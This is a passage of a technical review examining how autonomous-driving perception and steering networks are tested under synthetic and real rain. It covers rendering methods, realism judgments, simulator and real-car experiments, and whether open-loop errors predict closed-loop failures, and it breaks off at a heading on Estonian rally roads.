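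For the modelled camera, only 1.24% of the drops in 50 mm/h rain would cover at least one pixel, and the rest contribute only to the haze. The streaks are sparse and show up mainly against dark backgrounds, as they do in real photographs. The physics-based method still leaves out wet ground, reflections, cloud and drops on the lens.

### Rain learned from other footage

Image translation networks learn what rain looks like from photographs. UNIT, the network that *DeepRoad* uses, trains on a set of clear images and a set of rainy ones, which don't need to show the same scenes. Each set has its own encoder, and both encoders compress images into a shared latent space, where each image is represented by numbers meant to capture the scene's content without its weather. Two generators turn those numbers back into a picture, one in clear weather and one in rain. To make a sunny frame rainy, UNIT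 passes it through the clear encoder and then the rainy generator.

Training balances three demands. Each encoder and generator pair must be able to reproduce its own images. The generated images must fool a discriminator, a network that tries to tell them from real ones. And a clear image that UNIT turns rainy and then clear again must come back unchanged, which is the cycle-consistency loss:

$$x_1 \approx G_1(E_2(G_2(E_1(x_1))))$$

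$E_1$ and $G_1$ are the encoder and generator for clear images, and $E_2$ and $G_2$ those for rainy ones.

Cycle consistency does not guarantee that the road stays in the same place. If the rainy generator moved every lane line ten pixels to the left and the clear generator moved it back, the round trip would be perfect but the steering test would be invalid. The discriminator could reward the shift if roads in the rainy footage happened to lie further left. *DeepRoad* took all 1,000 rainy frames from one online video, "Rain on a car roof 1 hour ASMR", and excluded frames that showed the wipers. With only that drive as an example, UNIT could not separate the general features of rain from those of that road and camera.

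*DeepRoad* reports that its generated rain images are less sharp than the originals and treats this as a match with real rain. Tremblay and colleagues saw a similar blur from CycleGAN, another translation network, but considered it a fault. They argue that the network cannot separate the scene from the drops on the lens in its training photographs, so it learns to blur the whole picture, whereas real rain blurs only distant objects. If UNIT, the network *DeepRoad* used, did the same, some of the steering inconsistencies *DeepRoad* found are reactions to a uniform blur, and the objection to DeepTest applies to *DeepRoad* too.

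Translation networks also add false details. In one of Tremblay and colleagues' images, the wet street reflects a pole that does not exist. A steering network could mistake such a bright vertical smear for paint. Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026), in *Rain Beyond Streaks*, found that a translation network called TPSeNCE sometimes put puddles outside the ground area, and they discarded its bad images before showing the rest to raters. General-purpose image models have the same weakness. Wang, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *GSRAIN*, asked Gemini 3.1 Flash Image to make a street rainy as seen by three cameras, and it put an umbrella over a pedestrian in the left view only.

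### Diffusion models and the shape of the road

A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains, usually with a text prompt as a guide. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, compared three ways of using one on road images:

- Instruction editing redraws the whole image to follow a command such as "change season to autumn".
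- Inpainting copies the road pixels unchanged and repaints everything else.
- Inpainting with refinement then adds some noise to the whole picture and redraws it, using the edges in the original image as a guide.

Instruction editing can widen or bend the road. Inpainting avoids this by leaving the road unchanged, but the road then stays dry, which makes the method nearly useless for rain. Baresi and colleagues chose weather conditions that include fog, smoke and dust storms but not rain.

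To catch edits that altered the road, the researchers had another network mark the road pixels in the original and edited images. They rejected the edit if the similarity between the two marked areas was below 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. They then recruited people to judge whether pairs of images showed the same road shape and direction of turn, and kept the answers of 35 who passed control questions. At least two-thirds of them agreed on 87 of the 108 pairs. The software had accepted 51 of those 87, and people thought the road had changed in three of the 51, or 6%. The published figure is 3% because it divides by all 87. The software also rejected 16 pairs that people thought showed the same road.

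That is a respectable result for road shape. It is weaker evidence about lane markings, because the software treats the whole road surface as one area. A lane line could move half a metre within that area without changing the score.

People rated instruction editing the least realistic of the three methods, and it also exposed the most driving failures. Baresi and colleagues accept that the lack of realism may itself have misled the driving systems. So a tester who chooses an image generator by how many failures it finds may choose the one with the least realistic images.

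### Rain inside a reconstructed street

When a method edits one frame at a time, a puddle may disappear in the next frame. Adding the rain to a 3D model of the scene is one way to prevent this. Gaussian splatting builds such a model from photographs of a street, representing it as many soft, partly transparent ellipsoids that software can draw from new viewpoints. GSRAIN adds rain to this kind of model in two parts.

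The first part of the artificial rain is falling drops and haze. Wang and colleagues fitted the sizes, speeds and numbers of the drops to measured rainfall. A streak's length is the drop's speed multiplied by the exposure time, so a 1 mm drop falling at 3.4 metres per second leaves a streak of about 17 centimetres in a 0.05-second exposure. At a rainfall rate of 8.5 mm/h, drops more than about three metres away are too small to fill a pixel. Beyond that distance, large, faint ellipsoids represent the haze.

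The published numbers are enough for a rough check of the calibration. The average of drop volume times speed, multiplied by the number of drops per cubic metre, gives the amount of water reaching the ground.

| Intended rainfall | Drops per cubic metre | Rainfall implied by the drops |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 mm/h | 271 | 0.8 mm/h |
| 8.5 mm/h | 1,190 | 6.6 mm/h |
| 12.0 mm/h | 1,710 | 11.0 mm/h |

The simulated drops carry between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the intended amount of water. That is good agreement for this kind of simulation, and far better than an image filter with an adjustable rain setting.

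The second part, a one-step diffusion model, makes the street look wet. It takes each photograph and an estimate of which way every surface faces, which helps it put reflections on the ground. It also exchanges information between neighbouring camera views so that their colours and textures match. The software then refits the 3D scene to the repainted pictures. The diffusion model takes no rainfall figure as input, so the calibration covers the drops and the haze but not the wetness of the road.

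Wang and colleagues measured how realistic the wet look was with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of image features in generated and real pictures. A lower score means the generated pictures are closer to real ones. GSRAIN scored 149.09, while two competing methods scored 155.71 and 157.94. The lead is small, and the whole dataset contained only 161 rainy examples. If they calculated the score only on the fifth of the data they held back for testing, it is based on about 32 rainy pictures, and the difference could easily be chance.

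### What people and AI judges find realistic

Tremblay and colleagues asked 67 people to rate how realistic the rain looked in single images, six of each kind. On a scale from 0 to 1, real photographs averaged 0.77 and CycleGAN's translations 0.68, although the translations include the imaginary pole. Physics-based rain averaged 0.44 alone and 0.52 when added to CycleGAN's translations. Adding drops with a sounder physical basis made the translated images less convincing, so these ratings are a poor guide to physical accuracy.

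People seem to care about wet ground. Tijink and colleagues built their rain in stages, first streaks with fog, then reflections, then puddles, and included the three versions in a study with 77 participants. In the rankings, streaks with fog earned 1,073 points, adding reflections raised this to 1,272, and adding puddles raised it to 1,351. Reflections, which drawn streaks omit, thus added more points than puddles, and they also caused the largest extra drop in the accuracy of networks that label every pixel of a road scene.

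The same experiments show that a test's outcome can depend heavily on the choice of renderer. An earlier version of Tremblay and colleagues' physics-based rain lowered the pixel-labelling networks' accuracy well below its level in real rain, so a tester using only that method would have overestimated the effect of rain. Two other methods left accuracy close to its clear-weather level, which would have led a tester to underestimate the effect.

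How closely artificial rain matches real rain depends on which real photographs it is compared with. Tijink and colleagues' method had a better (lower) FID than TPSeNCE against one collection of rainy photographs (98 to 114) and a worse one against another (123 to 112). The second collection consists of in-car views, often with drops on the lens. Their method does not model such drops, and they note that other methods rarely do either, which is a serious gap for a camera behind a windscreen.

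Some researchers now use AI models instead of people to judge realism because the models are cheaper. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) had three models accept or reject edited versions of 40 clear-day images. The two filter libraries had acceptance rates of 62% and 64% on fog, but below 20% on rain. The best image editor reached 93.3% on rain, the same rate as real photographs of rain. One of the filter libraries failed almost always because the weather looked fake, while two of the image editors usually failed because they had changed the scene, which is a worse fault in a steering test.

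These acceptance rates are useful for ranking methods, but they don't prove that a picture passes for real. Ruck and colleagues point out that a generator may produce rain that is more obvious than a real drizzle and therefore easier to accept. AI judges can also disagree with people. In Tijink and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave first place to a method that human raters had ranked third out of four.

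In blind tests, images with edits other than weather can score close to real ones. *CoLT-Drive* (2026) reports average human ratings of 4.31 out of 5 for realism and 4.47 for plausibility across 250 synthetic images of rare road situations, slightly lower than for real photographs. *RainyGS* (2025), which also puts rain into a Gaussian scene, reports that 54 people preferred its results to those of competing methods, but this doesn't show that the results look real.

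### A comparison with measured rainfall

The most direct way to test the realism of artificial rain is to compare it with real rain of known intensity. For *A Comparative Study on the Machine Vision Realism of Rainfall Simulation Methods*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) collected 1,950 real images while measuring rainfall with a gauge, and graded the rain as light (below 2 mm/h), moderate or heavy (above 4 mm/h). They then produced three levels of artificial rain with sprinklers at two test sites, in three commercial or research simulators, and with one generative model.

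They measured how much fine detail the rain removed, using the squared brightness differences between nearby pixels. In real light rain, the middle half of the losses fell between 25% and 54%. In heavy rain the range was 41% to 73%, about the same as in moderate rain. The haze formula predicts much smaller losses. At 2 mm/h, an object 100 metres away would lose only about 5% of its contrast, or 10% on this squared measure. Water on the lens and dim light probably caused most of the loss, though some of it may reflect the different scenes in the dry and wet pictures.

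No method matched real rain on every measure. One simulator came closest, and its loss of detail stayed within the range of real rain at all three levels. The generative model removed too much detail at every level, though it removed the least in its "heavy" rain. At one of the test sites, more water led to less damage, so using real water from a sprinkler evidently doesn't guarantee realistic rain.

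Chen and colleagues also ran a pedestrian detector on the images. Real rain never made it miss the pedestrian, who stood 20 metres away, and did not significantly change its confidence, so this test could do little to distinguish good artificial rain from bad. The ranges for real rain are also a lenient standard because they come from many places, while each artificial method used a single scene. None of the measures concerned steering.

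### How testers decide how severe an effect should be

Studies also use different scales for the severity of rain. Tremblay and colleagues call 5 mm/h very light rain, while Chen and colleagues call it heavy. Tremblay and colleagues go up to 200 mm/h, and GSRAIN stops at 13 mm/h. Chen and colleagues used three simulators, and produced "heavy rain" by setting the rain control to 50% in one, 90% in another and 100% in the third.

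Filters such as blur or contrast have no physical unit. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 kinds of image change from earlier work and kept 32. They dropped CycleGAN and style transfer, partly because style transfer distorted scenes too much, and rejected changes such as large rotations that could make the right steering command impossible to determine. They strengthened each remaining effect until they could no longer understand the scene, set the maximum one level below that point, and divided the range up to the maximum into five equal steps.

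The reasoning is sensible, because if a person can't make out the road, there is no agreed answer to judge the network against. But the procedure assumes that people stop being able to understand a scene and to steer through it at about the same level of degradation. Someone may recognise a left-hand bend in a badly degraded picture without being able to place the lane edge to within half a metre. Conversely, a driver sees the road in motion and may be able to follow it through blur that makes any single frame unreadable.

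Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco judged the images themselves, without a panel. Someone who watches an image gradually get worse already knows what it shows, and can probably still recognise it when a person seeing it for the first time could not. Their maximum may therefore be too severe for a driver who is new to the scene.

Equal increases in a setting also don't produce equal increases in difficulty. If a tester raises β in the haze formula from 0.01 to 0.05 per metre in steps of 0.01, an object 100 metres away keeps 37%, 14%, 5%, 2% and 1% of its contrast at the five levels, so most of the loss has occurred by the second. Lane paint ten metres away keeps 90%, 82%, 74%, 67% and 61%, so the difficulty would rise more gradually for a network that steers by the nearest markings.

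## Experiments in driving simulators

Driving simulators allow closed-loop tests without a real car. Testers can count lane departures and collisions directly, instead of inferring them from steering angles, and can drive the same road again in different weather.

### How a steering error moves the car

The bicycle model is the simplest useful description of a steered car. It treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another. A car with wheelbase $L$ (the distance between its axles) and a front wheel turned by an angle δ follows a circle of radius $L/\tan\delta$. If the wheel should have pointed straight ahead, the car's sideways movement after a time $t$ at speed $v$ is about

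$$y \approx \frac{v^2t^2\tan\delta}{2L}$$

With a 2.8-metre wheelbase, a constant steering error of 2 degrees puts the car on a circle with a radius of 80 metres. In one second it moves about 0.2 metres sideways at 20 km/h and about 4.8 metres at 100 km/h, which is more than the width of a lane. The formula leaves out tyre slip and any correction by the network. At 100 km/h, a real car would slide and follow a wider curve, because staying on the circle takes a sideways acceleration of almost 1 g, about the limit for ordinary tyres on dry asphalt.

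Because $vt$ is the distance travelled, the drift over a given distance is the same at any speed. A car with 85 centimetres to spare on each side crosses the lane line after about 12 metres. That takes 2.1 seconds at 20 km/h, or 42 camera frames at 20 frames per second. At 100 km/h it takes 0.4 seconds, or eight frames, so the network has far fewer chances to correct the error.

An error on a single frame has little effect, since the network can steer back over the next few frames. Even a lasting bias doesn't always take the car off the road. Suppose a network smoothly steers back towards the centre by 2 degrees for every metre the car is off course. With a constant bias of 2 degrees, the car settles one metre from the centre, where the bias and the correction cancel out. If rain also halves the correction, the car settles two metres out, in the next lane. Recordings of good driving can reveal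 the bias but provide little evidence of whether the correction still works.

### One network design in two simulators

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco applied their collection of image changes to a DAVE-2-style network while it drove in the Udacity simulator and in a simulator of the Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale radio-controlled car. The network controls both steering and throttle. They trained a separate copy in each simulator on recordings of a human driver.

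Each version drove ten roads with each image change at five severities, for a total of 50 runs per change. A run failed if the car left the road or took longer than 200 seconds. Each road was a chain of eight 25-metre segments with bends of up to 35 degrees, and the network could complete all ten roads when the images were unaltered (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026, *PerturbationDrive*).

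The table gives the share of runs completed and the average time of those runs.

| Image change | Udacity, completed | Donkey Car, completed | Udacity, time | Donkey Car, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 97 s | 102 s |
| Snow | 30% | 96% | 33 s | 75 s |
| Fog | 54% | 90% | 52 s | 82 s |
| Poisson noise (fine grain) | 100% | 98% | 50 s | 52 s |
| False colours | 24% | 82% | 41 s | 90 s |
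| Contrast | 90% | 52% | 93 s | 92 s |
| Stronger saturation | 68% | 46% | 119 s | 132 s |

The benchmark has no rain overlay, so snow, fog and blur are the nearest equivalents. The 2026 version of the software adds moving rain streaks and drops that slide down the lens.

Lambertenghi and colleagues think the difference between the simulators probably comes from how they model the car. The Udacity simulator calculates friction at the wheels, whereas the Donkey Car simulator converts commands directly into movement. That could explain the results for snow and fog, but not those for contrast and saturation, where the Donkey Car did worse. If its simulator simply reduced the effect of steering errors, one would expect it to do so under those changes too.

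Training the networks separately is at least as plausible a cause. Each network learns to use whatever marks the road in its own simulator, perhaps colour in one and contrast in the other. False colours would then ruin the steering in the first simulator but hardly affect it in the second, much as the table shows. If this explanation is right, a result for DAVE-2 in snow applies only to networks trained on similar images.

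Speed probably contributed as well. With the snow overlay, completed runs in the Udacity simulator took a third of the usual time, so the car was going about three times as fast, compared with only about 1.4 times as fast in the Donkey Car simulator. Some of the 35 failures in snow may therefore be due more to the throttle than to the steering. But speed cannot explain all the failures, since the Udacity car was about as fast with Poisson noise as with fog, yet it completed every run with the noise and left the road 23 times in the fog. The run times are also only a rough guide to speed because they leave out the failed runs.

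Snow made the Donkey Car's steering much less steady, even though the car nearly always reached the end of the road. The study measures steadiness by jitter, which is how quickly the car's distance from the lane centre changes, relative to the lane width. In completed runs, snow raised jitter from 2.5% to 10.2% in the Donkey Car simulator and from 2.8% to 13.8% in the Udacity simulator.

### The simulator's own weather on new roads

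The Udacity simulator can also draw weather as part of the scene. For a second experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues trained a network in clear conditions on the driving of an automatic controller that followed a known route. They then tested it on new roads, five of which were very different from the training roads. These are the results before the fine-tuning that later improved them:

| Conditions | Success rate | Roads completed |
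|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64% | 9 of 14 |
| Rain | 42% | 6 of 14 |
| Snow | 35% | 5 of 14 |
| Fog | 14% | 2 of 14 |

The paper gives the number of test roads as 15, but the percentages and the failure counts only fit 14.

The network failed on five roads in clear weather and eight in rain, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In fog it failed on seven more roads than in clear weather, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Darkness was also worse than rain, with a success rate of 21% in each of two night scenes, one under moonlight and one under stars.

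The simulator's snow slowed the car down, whereas the snow overlay had made it speed up. Completed runs took 49 seconds in the simulator's snow and 28 seconds in clear weather. The networks and roads were different and only five runs in snow succeeded, but the contrast is a reason not to treat an overlay as a substitute for simulated weather.

### Braking in a reconstructed street

The GSRAIN team (Wang and colleagues) used their reconstructed streets to test UniAD, a network that turns camera images into a planned path. They ran two situations in closed loop, each in clear weather and at three rainfall rates. In the first, another car cuts in 10 metres ahead while both cars travel at 5 metres per second. In the second, UniAD approaches a stationary car from 40 metres away at 10 metres per second.

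| Rainfall | Cut-in: collision | Cut-in: shortest time to collision | Stationary car: collision | Stationary car: shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.11 s | No | 0.25 s |
| 1.2 mm/h | No | 0.15 s | No | 0.26 s |
| 8.5 mm/h | Yes | 0 s | No | 0.18 s |
| 12.0 mm/h | Yes | 0 s | No | 0.25 s |

In the cut-in, the time to collision, which is the gap between the cars divided by their closing speed, fell to 0.11 seconds even in clear weather. At a closing speed of 2 metres per second, that is a gap of 22 centimetres. UniAD barely avoided the other car, so a small disturbance would have been enough to cause a crash. Wang and colleagues found that UniAD generally drove faster in rain than in clear weather between the first and fourth seconds, whereas a careful driver would slow down.

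With the stationary car, the margin was smallest at 8.5 mm/h and about the same at 12 mm/h as in clear weather, so it did not shrink steadily as the rain grew heavier. The results list one outcome per condition, so they don't show how much the margin varies between identical runs. Because UniAD drove straight ahead in both situations, the collisions are evidence that rain can delay its braking but don't show how rain affects its steering.

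### Whether errors on recorded images predict failures

Simulation is slow. Ul Haq and colleagues needed about 350 hours for just over 700 scenarios, or roughly half an hour each. Testers could skip much of this work if open-loop errors predicted closed-loop failures, but researchers disagree about how well those errors predict them.

Codevilla's team trained 45 networks in CARLA, an open-source city-driving simulator, varying the amount of training data, the network's depth and the training method. They trained the networks in one town in four kinds of weather, including heavy rain, and tested them in a second town in weather new to them, soft rain at sunset. Each test had 25 trips. The correlation between mean squared error and the share of successful trips had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.54 with recordings in which the team deliberately disturbed the steering,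 and to 0.77 with images from the side cameras as well as the centre one.

Two of the networks had the same mean squared error (MSE) in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 1 of 25 trips and the other completed 14. In another pair with similar errors, one network drove well and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A brief error at a junction can therefore be serious, because the car may not get another chance to take the turn.

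The correlation of 0.39 probably understates how useful open-loop tests are for weeding out bad networks. The team calculated it after discarding the half of the networks with the largest open-loop errors, and narrowing the range usually weakens a correlation. It measures how well the tests distinguish among networks that already look good, which is a harder task.

Codevilla expected that adding up the errors over consecutive frames, which brings out a lasting bias, would predict crashes better, but it did not improve the correlation. This result fits poorly with the idea that lasting bias is the main danger. The correlation may not have improved because the recordings contain few views from a car that has already drifted.

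Ul Haq and colleagues compared individual scenarios instead of whole networks. They ran the networks Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda in PreScan, a commercial simulator, on 90 combinations of road, traffic and weather, including rain, snow and fog. A closed-loop run failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the lane centre. An open-loop test failed if the average steering error was at least 0.1, which the team treated as 2.5 degrees.

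| Network | Closed-loop failures, of 90 | Failures the open-loop test missed | Scenarios where the tests disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 40 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 57 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 76 | 53 | 60.0% |

In one scenario, the steering error on every frame was below 1 degree, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. This is unsurprising, since under the bicycle model a constant error of 1 degree would take a car that far off course in 22 metres.

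The same model suggests that the open-loop limit was too lenient. Ul Haq and colleagues chose 2.5 degrees because they calculated that it would take a car one metre off course in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is correct for a car travelling in a straight line 2.5 degrees off its proper direction, but a car whose wheels stay turned by 2.5 degrees follows a curve and ends up nearly four metres off. A limit that matched the closed-loop test would be about 0.6 degrees, or 0.025 in the team's units. All three networks had larger average errors than that on Udacity's own dry recordings, so they would have failed even without added bad weather.

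The study also found that large open-loop errors reliably signal danger, since 74 of the 76 failed open-loop tests matched a closed-loop failure. But about 64 matches would be expected by chance, because these networks, trained on real video, failed at least 80% of the simulated scenarios.

The team also looked for conditions in which the two kinds of test agree, so that engineers could safely skip the simulator. No rule predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy. Rain appeared in only one rule, for Komanda, whose tests agreed 59% of the time in rain on roads without buildings.

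In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the earlier conference version of this study and found high agreement between the two kinds of test. They had two main objections to the original. It averaged the error over a whole drive, mixing the few bad seconds before a lane departure with a long stretch of good steering. It also took its "correct" angles from an autopilot that followed a different path from the network, so the two had different camera views.

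Stocco and colleagues retrained Autumn and Chauffeur for the Donkey Car simulator and a small physical car. They corrupted the camera images in 18 ways, such as adding fog, while the networks drove. For each failure, they examined only the preceding three seconds, or 63 frames. They matched each frame to the most similar image in the training recordings and treated the human driver's steering for that image as correct. In most cases, large steering errors built up before the car left the road.

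This is good evidence that the failures have visible causes in the steering output, but weaker evidence that open-loop tests can replace closed-loop ones. A tester who has only recordings can't pick out the three seconds before a failure, because the car in the recordings never fails. The images in those three seconds also come from the network's own bad driving. The choice of runs makes agreement more likely, too, because every run with damaged images ended in failure and every successful run used undamaged images. A measure that only detected fog would have agreed with the closed-loop result each time. A test of whether steering errors predict failure in fog would have to include foggy runs in which the car stayed on the road.

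The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Stocco and colleagues found that errors can be large before a lane departure, but open-loop tests usually use recordings of good driving, where those errors may not appear. The improvement Codevilla's team got from side cameras supports this explanation.

For newer networks that plan a path, the choice of open-loop measure matters a lot. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compares published scores for seven systems and finds no significant relationship between average distance error and closed-loop driving. It reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but the values it lists give about −0.14. *DriveE2E* (2025) also finds that the system with the smallest distance error, VAD, drove less well than UniAD, though the system with the largest error also drove the worst.

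The PDM score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. It measures whether the planned path would hit something or leave the road, and how much progress the car would make. The clearest exception was SafeDrive, which ranked third on the PDM score but fifth in closed-loop driving. It scored best on avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but the closed-loop benchmark multiplies a route's score by 0.7 when a car drives too slowly. In a rain test, such a rule could penalise a system for sensibly slowing down.

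## Tests on real cars and crash investigations

A simulator has to imitate the camera, the windscreen and the car, and any of these imitations can be wrong. Tests on real roads avoid this problem, but they are slow and can damage the car, so researchers can usually do only a few runs in a few conditions.

The most detailed evidence on rain comes from the real-car study that Lambertenghi and colleagues published in 2026. A DAVE-2-style network steered a full-size Volkswagen Passat at 20 km/h along a 450-metre public street. The street has three curves and no lane markings, and parked cars partly block the right-hand lane, so the network had to find the drivable part of the road.

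### Recorded data, replay and driving

The team tested 41 kinds of image change, each at five severities, on a 128-second recording of the street in cloudy weather (3,840 images). They compared the network's steering for each altered image with its steering for the original. Their MSE is the average squared difference between the two and, like DeepRoad's count, does not compare the network with a human driver.

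Next, the team replayed recorded camera data on the car's own computers and applied the changes as the frames arrived, to test whether each change could be computed fast enough. The camera delivers a frame about every 33 milliseconds, during which the car travels 18 centimetres. If a change takes longer than that to compute, the network steers by outdated images, and a tester can't separate the harm done by the change from the harm done by the delay. Five of the 41 changes were too slow, including rain streaks and fog.

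Finally, the team altered the live camera feed while the network drove. They started each image change at its highest severity and reduced the severity until the car completed the route. They recorded five kinds of failure: a collision, leaving the road on a straight, steering too little in a bend (understeer), steering too much (oversteer), and an "erratic start", in which the steering swung so violently that the run could not begin.

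### How well the recordings predicted the driving

The rank correlation between mean squared error on recordings and failure rate on the road was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.64), so tests on recordings can partly predict failures on the road. But when Lambertenghi and colleagues listed the five worst combinations of image change and severity for each kind of test, the two lists had no entry in common.

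The lack of overlap makes the disagreement look larger than it is. The results list one outcome for each image change at each severity, so the failure rate of each combination is apparently either 0 or 100%. By that count, 36 combinations failed and tie for worst on the road, so choosing five of them is close to arbitrary. The four image changes with the highest average MSE offline all failed on the road at severities 3, 4 and 5.

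The correlation is better evidence, and it still leaves room for large exceptions in both directions.

| Image change | Average MSE on recordings | Highest severity completed on the road | Failures above that severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | 1 | Erratic start |
| False colours | 1.76 | 2 | Collision |
| Rain streaks | 1.26 | Not driven | – |
| Frost | 1.11 | 1 | Oversteer, collision |
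| Raindrops | 0.80 | 5 | None |
| Histogram equalisation (redistributed brightness) | 0.65 | 5 | None |
| Fog | 0.48 | Not driven | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | 2 | Oversteer |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | 2 | Oversteer |
| High-pass filter (keeps mainly edges and fine detail) | 0.10 | 4 | Collision |

The steering values appear to be in radians at the steering wheel. If so, an MSE of 0.80 corresponds to a typical deviation of 51 degrees at the steering wheel, or about 3.4 degrees at the road wheels. A constant error of that size would take the car a metre off course within about ten metres. The car still completed the route with synthetic raindrops, so probably either the deviations changed direction often enough to cancel out or the network corrected them, though the MSE can't distinguish between the two.

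Averaging over 3,840 images can also hide a brief error at a critical place. With the high-pass filter, the car completed 96% of the route before it hit something. Failures clustered at particular points on the street. At one spot near the middle, oversteer occurred with image changes from five of the six categories the team used, including noise, blur and weather.

Runs without a failure could also go badly, and the team used two measures to detect this. They calculated the cross-track error from a reference region based on three normal drives. For runs that failed, they left out the last five metres, so that the final swerve would not dominate the result. Steering jitter is the average change from one steering command $s_t$ to the next:

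$$J=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}|s_{t+1}-s_t|$$

Cross-track error measures how far the car is from the right line, and jitter measures how restless the steering is. A car can therefore drive smoothly along the wrong line, or stay near the right line with restless steering. With altered white balance, for example, the average cross-track error was 1.02 metres and the jitter was 3.43. With artificial lightning, the car stayed closer to the line, with an average error of 0.60 metres, but the jitter rose to 10.07. The car completed the route at the highest severity in both cases.

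The cross-track errors are hard to interpret because the results don't include a run with unaltered images on the same stretch. The white-balance change hardly affected the steering on recordings (its MSE was only 0.01), so an error of about a metre may be normal for this network.

### Rain streaks, synthetic drops and real drops

Rain streaks had the seventh-highest average MSE of the 41 image changes. Their effect was strong even at mild settings, since the MSE at the worst of the five severities was 1.64, only 30% above the average for all five. But with rain streaks, the software needed an average of 40 milliseconds per frame, 7 more than the limit. The team therefore never drove with this effect, and it is unknown whether the car would have completed the street.

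Adding synthetic raindrops to the lens took only 6 milliseconds. The raindrops ranked ninth offline, and the car completed the route at the highest severity. Its steering was steadier than under all but one of the other image changes, with a jitter of 3.32.

The team then drove in real weather, with three runs per condition. These are the results for the original network:

| Condition | Runs completed | How the other runs ended | Share of the route covered in failed runs |
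|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | – | – |
| Wet ground | 1 of 3 | Left the road, collision | 42% and 62% |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | Collision, oversteer twice | 35% to 61% |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | Oversteer twice, collision | 43% to 60% |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | Three collisions | 13%, 14% and 67% |

With real raindrops, the average cross-track error rose from 1.18 to 1.74 metres, but the average jitter fell from 0.64 to 0.53. The rain seems to have made the network steer steadily along the wrong line. This evidence is limited because the rain figures cover only the part of the route before each failure. The jitter values are evidently on a different scale from those for the synthetic changes.

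The raindrop results are unlikely to be due to chance. If weather made no difference and three of the six runs were going to fail anyway, the probability of all three being the rainy ones would be 1 in 20. For wet ground, the corresponding probability is 1 in 5, so that evidence is much weaker.

The contrast between real and synthetic drops is also uncertain, because it rests on three failed runs with real drops and one successful run with synthetic drops. If the type of drop made no difference and only one of the four runs was going to succeed, there was a 1 in 4 chance that it would be the synthetic one.

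The longer route in the real conditions probably does not explain the contrast. The synthetic tests used a shorter stretch that starts 70 metres into the street and includes two of the three curves. If the percentages refer to distance, the failures with real drops happened between about 160 and 275 metres, well past the part the synthetic tests skipped. They may have happened at the same spot in the middle of the street where other image changes caused oversteer. But two of the three failures in sun glare happened within the first 65 metres, so the shorter route would have missed them.

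The starting point could still have had some effect. On the full route, the car drove the first part of the street before reaching the difficult section, and may have drifted off its usual line by then. It had less time to drift on the shorter route, which started closer to that section.

A more likely explanation is that real rain changed more than the synthetic effect did. The synthetic effect only added drops to normal images, while real rain can also bring a wet road and dim light. The software may also have done a poor job of simulating how real drops bend light.

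Poor tyre grip is an unlikely cause. Driving around a bend with a 20-metre radius at 20 km/h takes a sideways acceleration of only 0.16 g, well within the grip of ordinary tyres on wet asphalt. A fine-tuned copy of the network, which alternated runs with the original in the same conditions, completed every run, so the street was passable.

### One street and one car

Lambertenghi and colleagues trained the network on one street in autumn and tested it on the same street in winter, with different cars parked along the road. An unfamiliar road therefore doesn't explain its failures in rain. But the network may have learned to rely on landmarks particular to this street, such as a certain house or tree, which drops could easily hide. A network trained on thousands of roads would be less likely to rely on any single landmark.

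The network also seems to have driven with little margin for error even in normal weather, so a small disturbance could be enough to make it fail. Its average cross-track error of 1.18 metres is large for a narrow street, although parked cars may have forced the test car onto a different line from the reference drives. The study is good evidence that real drops can cause failures in a network like this, but it used only one car, one camera position and three runs per condition, so it can't provide a failure rate for other cars or roads.

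### A modular LiDAR system on the same street

The team also tested a modular system, Autoware Mini, on the Passat. The system uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. Its software groups the measured points into objects and draws a box around each. A planner then uses a detailed map to choose a path around the boxes, and a controller follows that path. The system does not have to find the road in an image, but it can fail to detect parked cars.

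Software imitated rain by weakening the laser returns and removing some of the distant points. The system kept an average of 91% of its usual detections on recordings, but it failed on the road at all three severities tested. It understeered at the lowest severity and had collisions at the other two. The team could not drive with a more physically detailed rain model because it took 851 milliseconds per scan, far over the 200-millisecond limit.

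Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that parked cars briefly vanished from the system's detections and then reappeared. The planner would then have to keep changing its path, which could explain how a small average loss of detections leads to a collision. In both systems, a short error at the wrong moment can do more harm than the average suggests. The LiDAR recordings were less predictive of driving performance than the camera recordings, with a correlation of 0.40 between lost detections and failure rate.

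The LiDAR system mostly failed by hitting things, while the camera network also steered too much or too little or swung the wheel at the start. The team attributes this difference partly to system design, because an end-to-end network turns an altered image directly into a steering command. That is plausible, but the systems also used different sensors, so the experiment can't separate the effects of design and sensor.

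The results also can't show whether the camera or the LiDAR system copes better with bad weather. Of the 20 LiDAR changes the team drove with, 16 caused a failure at some severity, compared with 15 of the 36 camera changes. But the two sets of changes have different severity scales, and the LiDAR route was longer.

### End-to-end steering on Estonian rally roads

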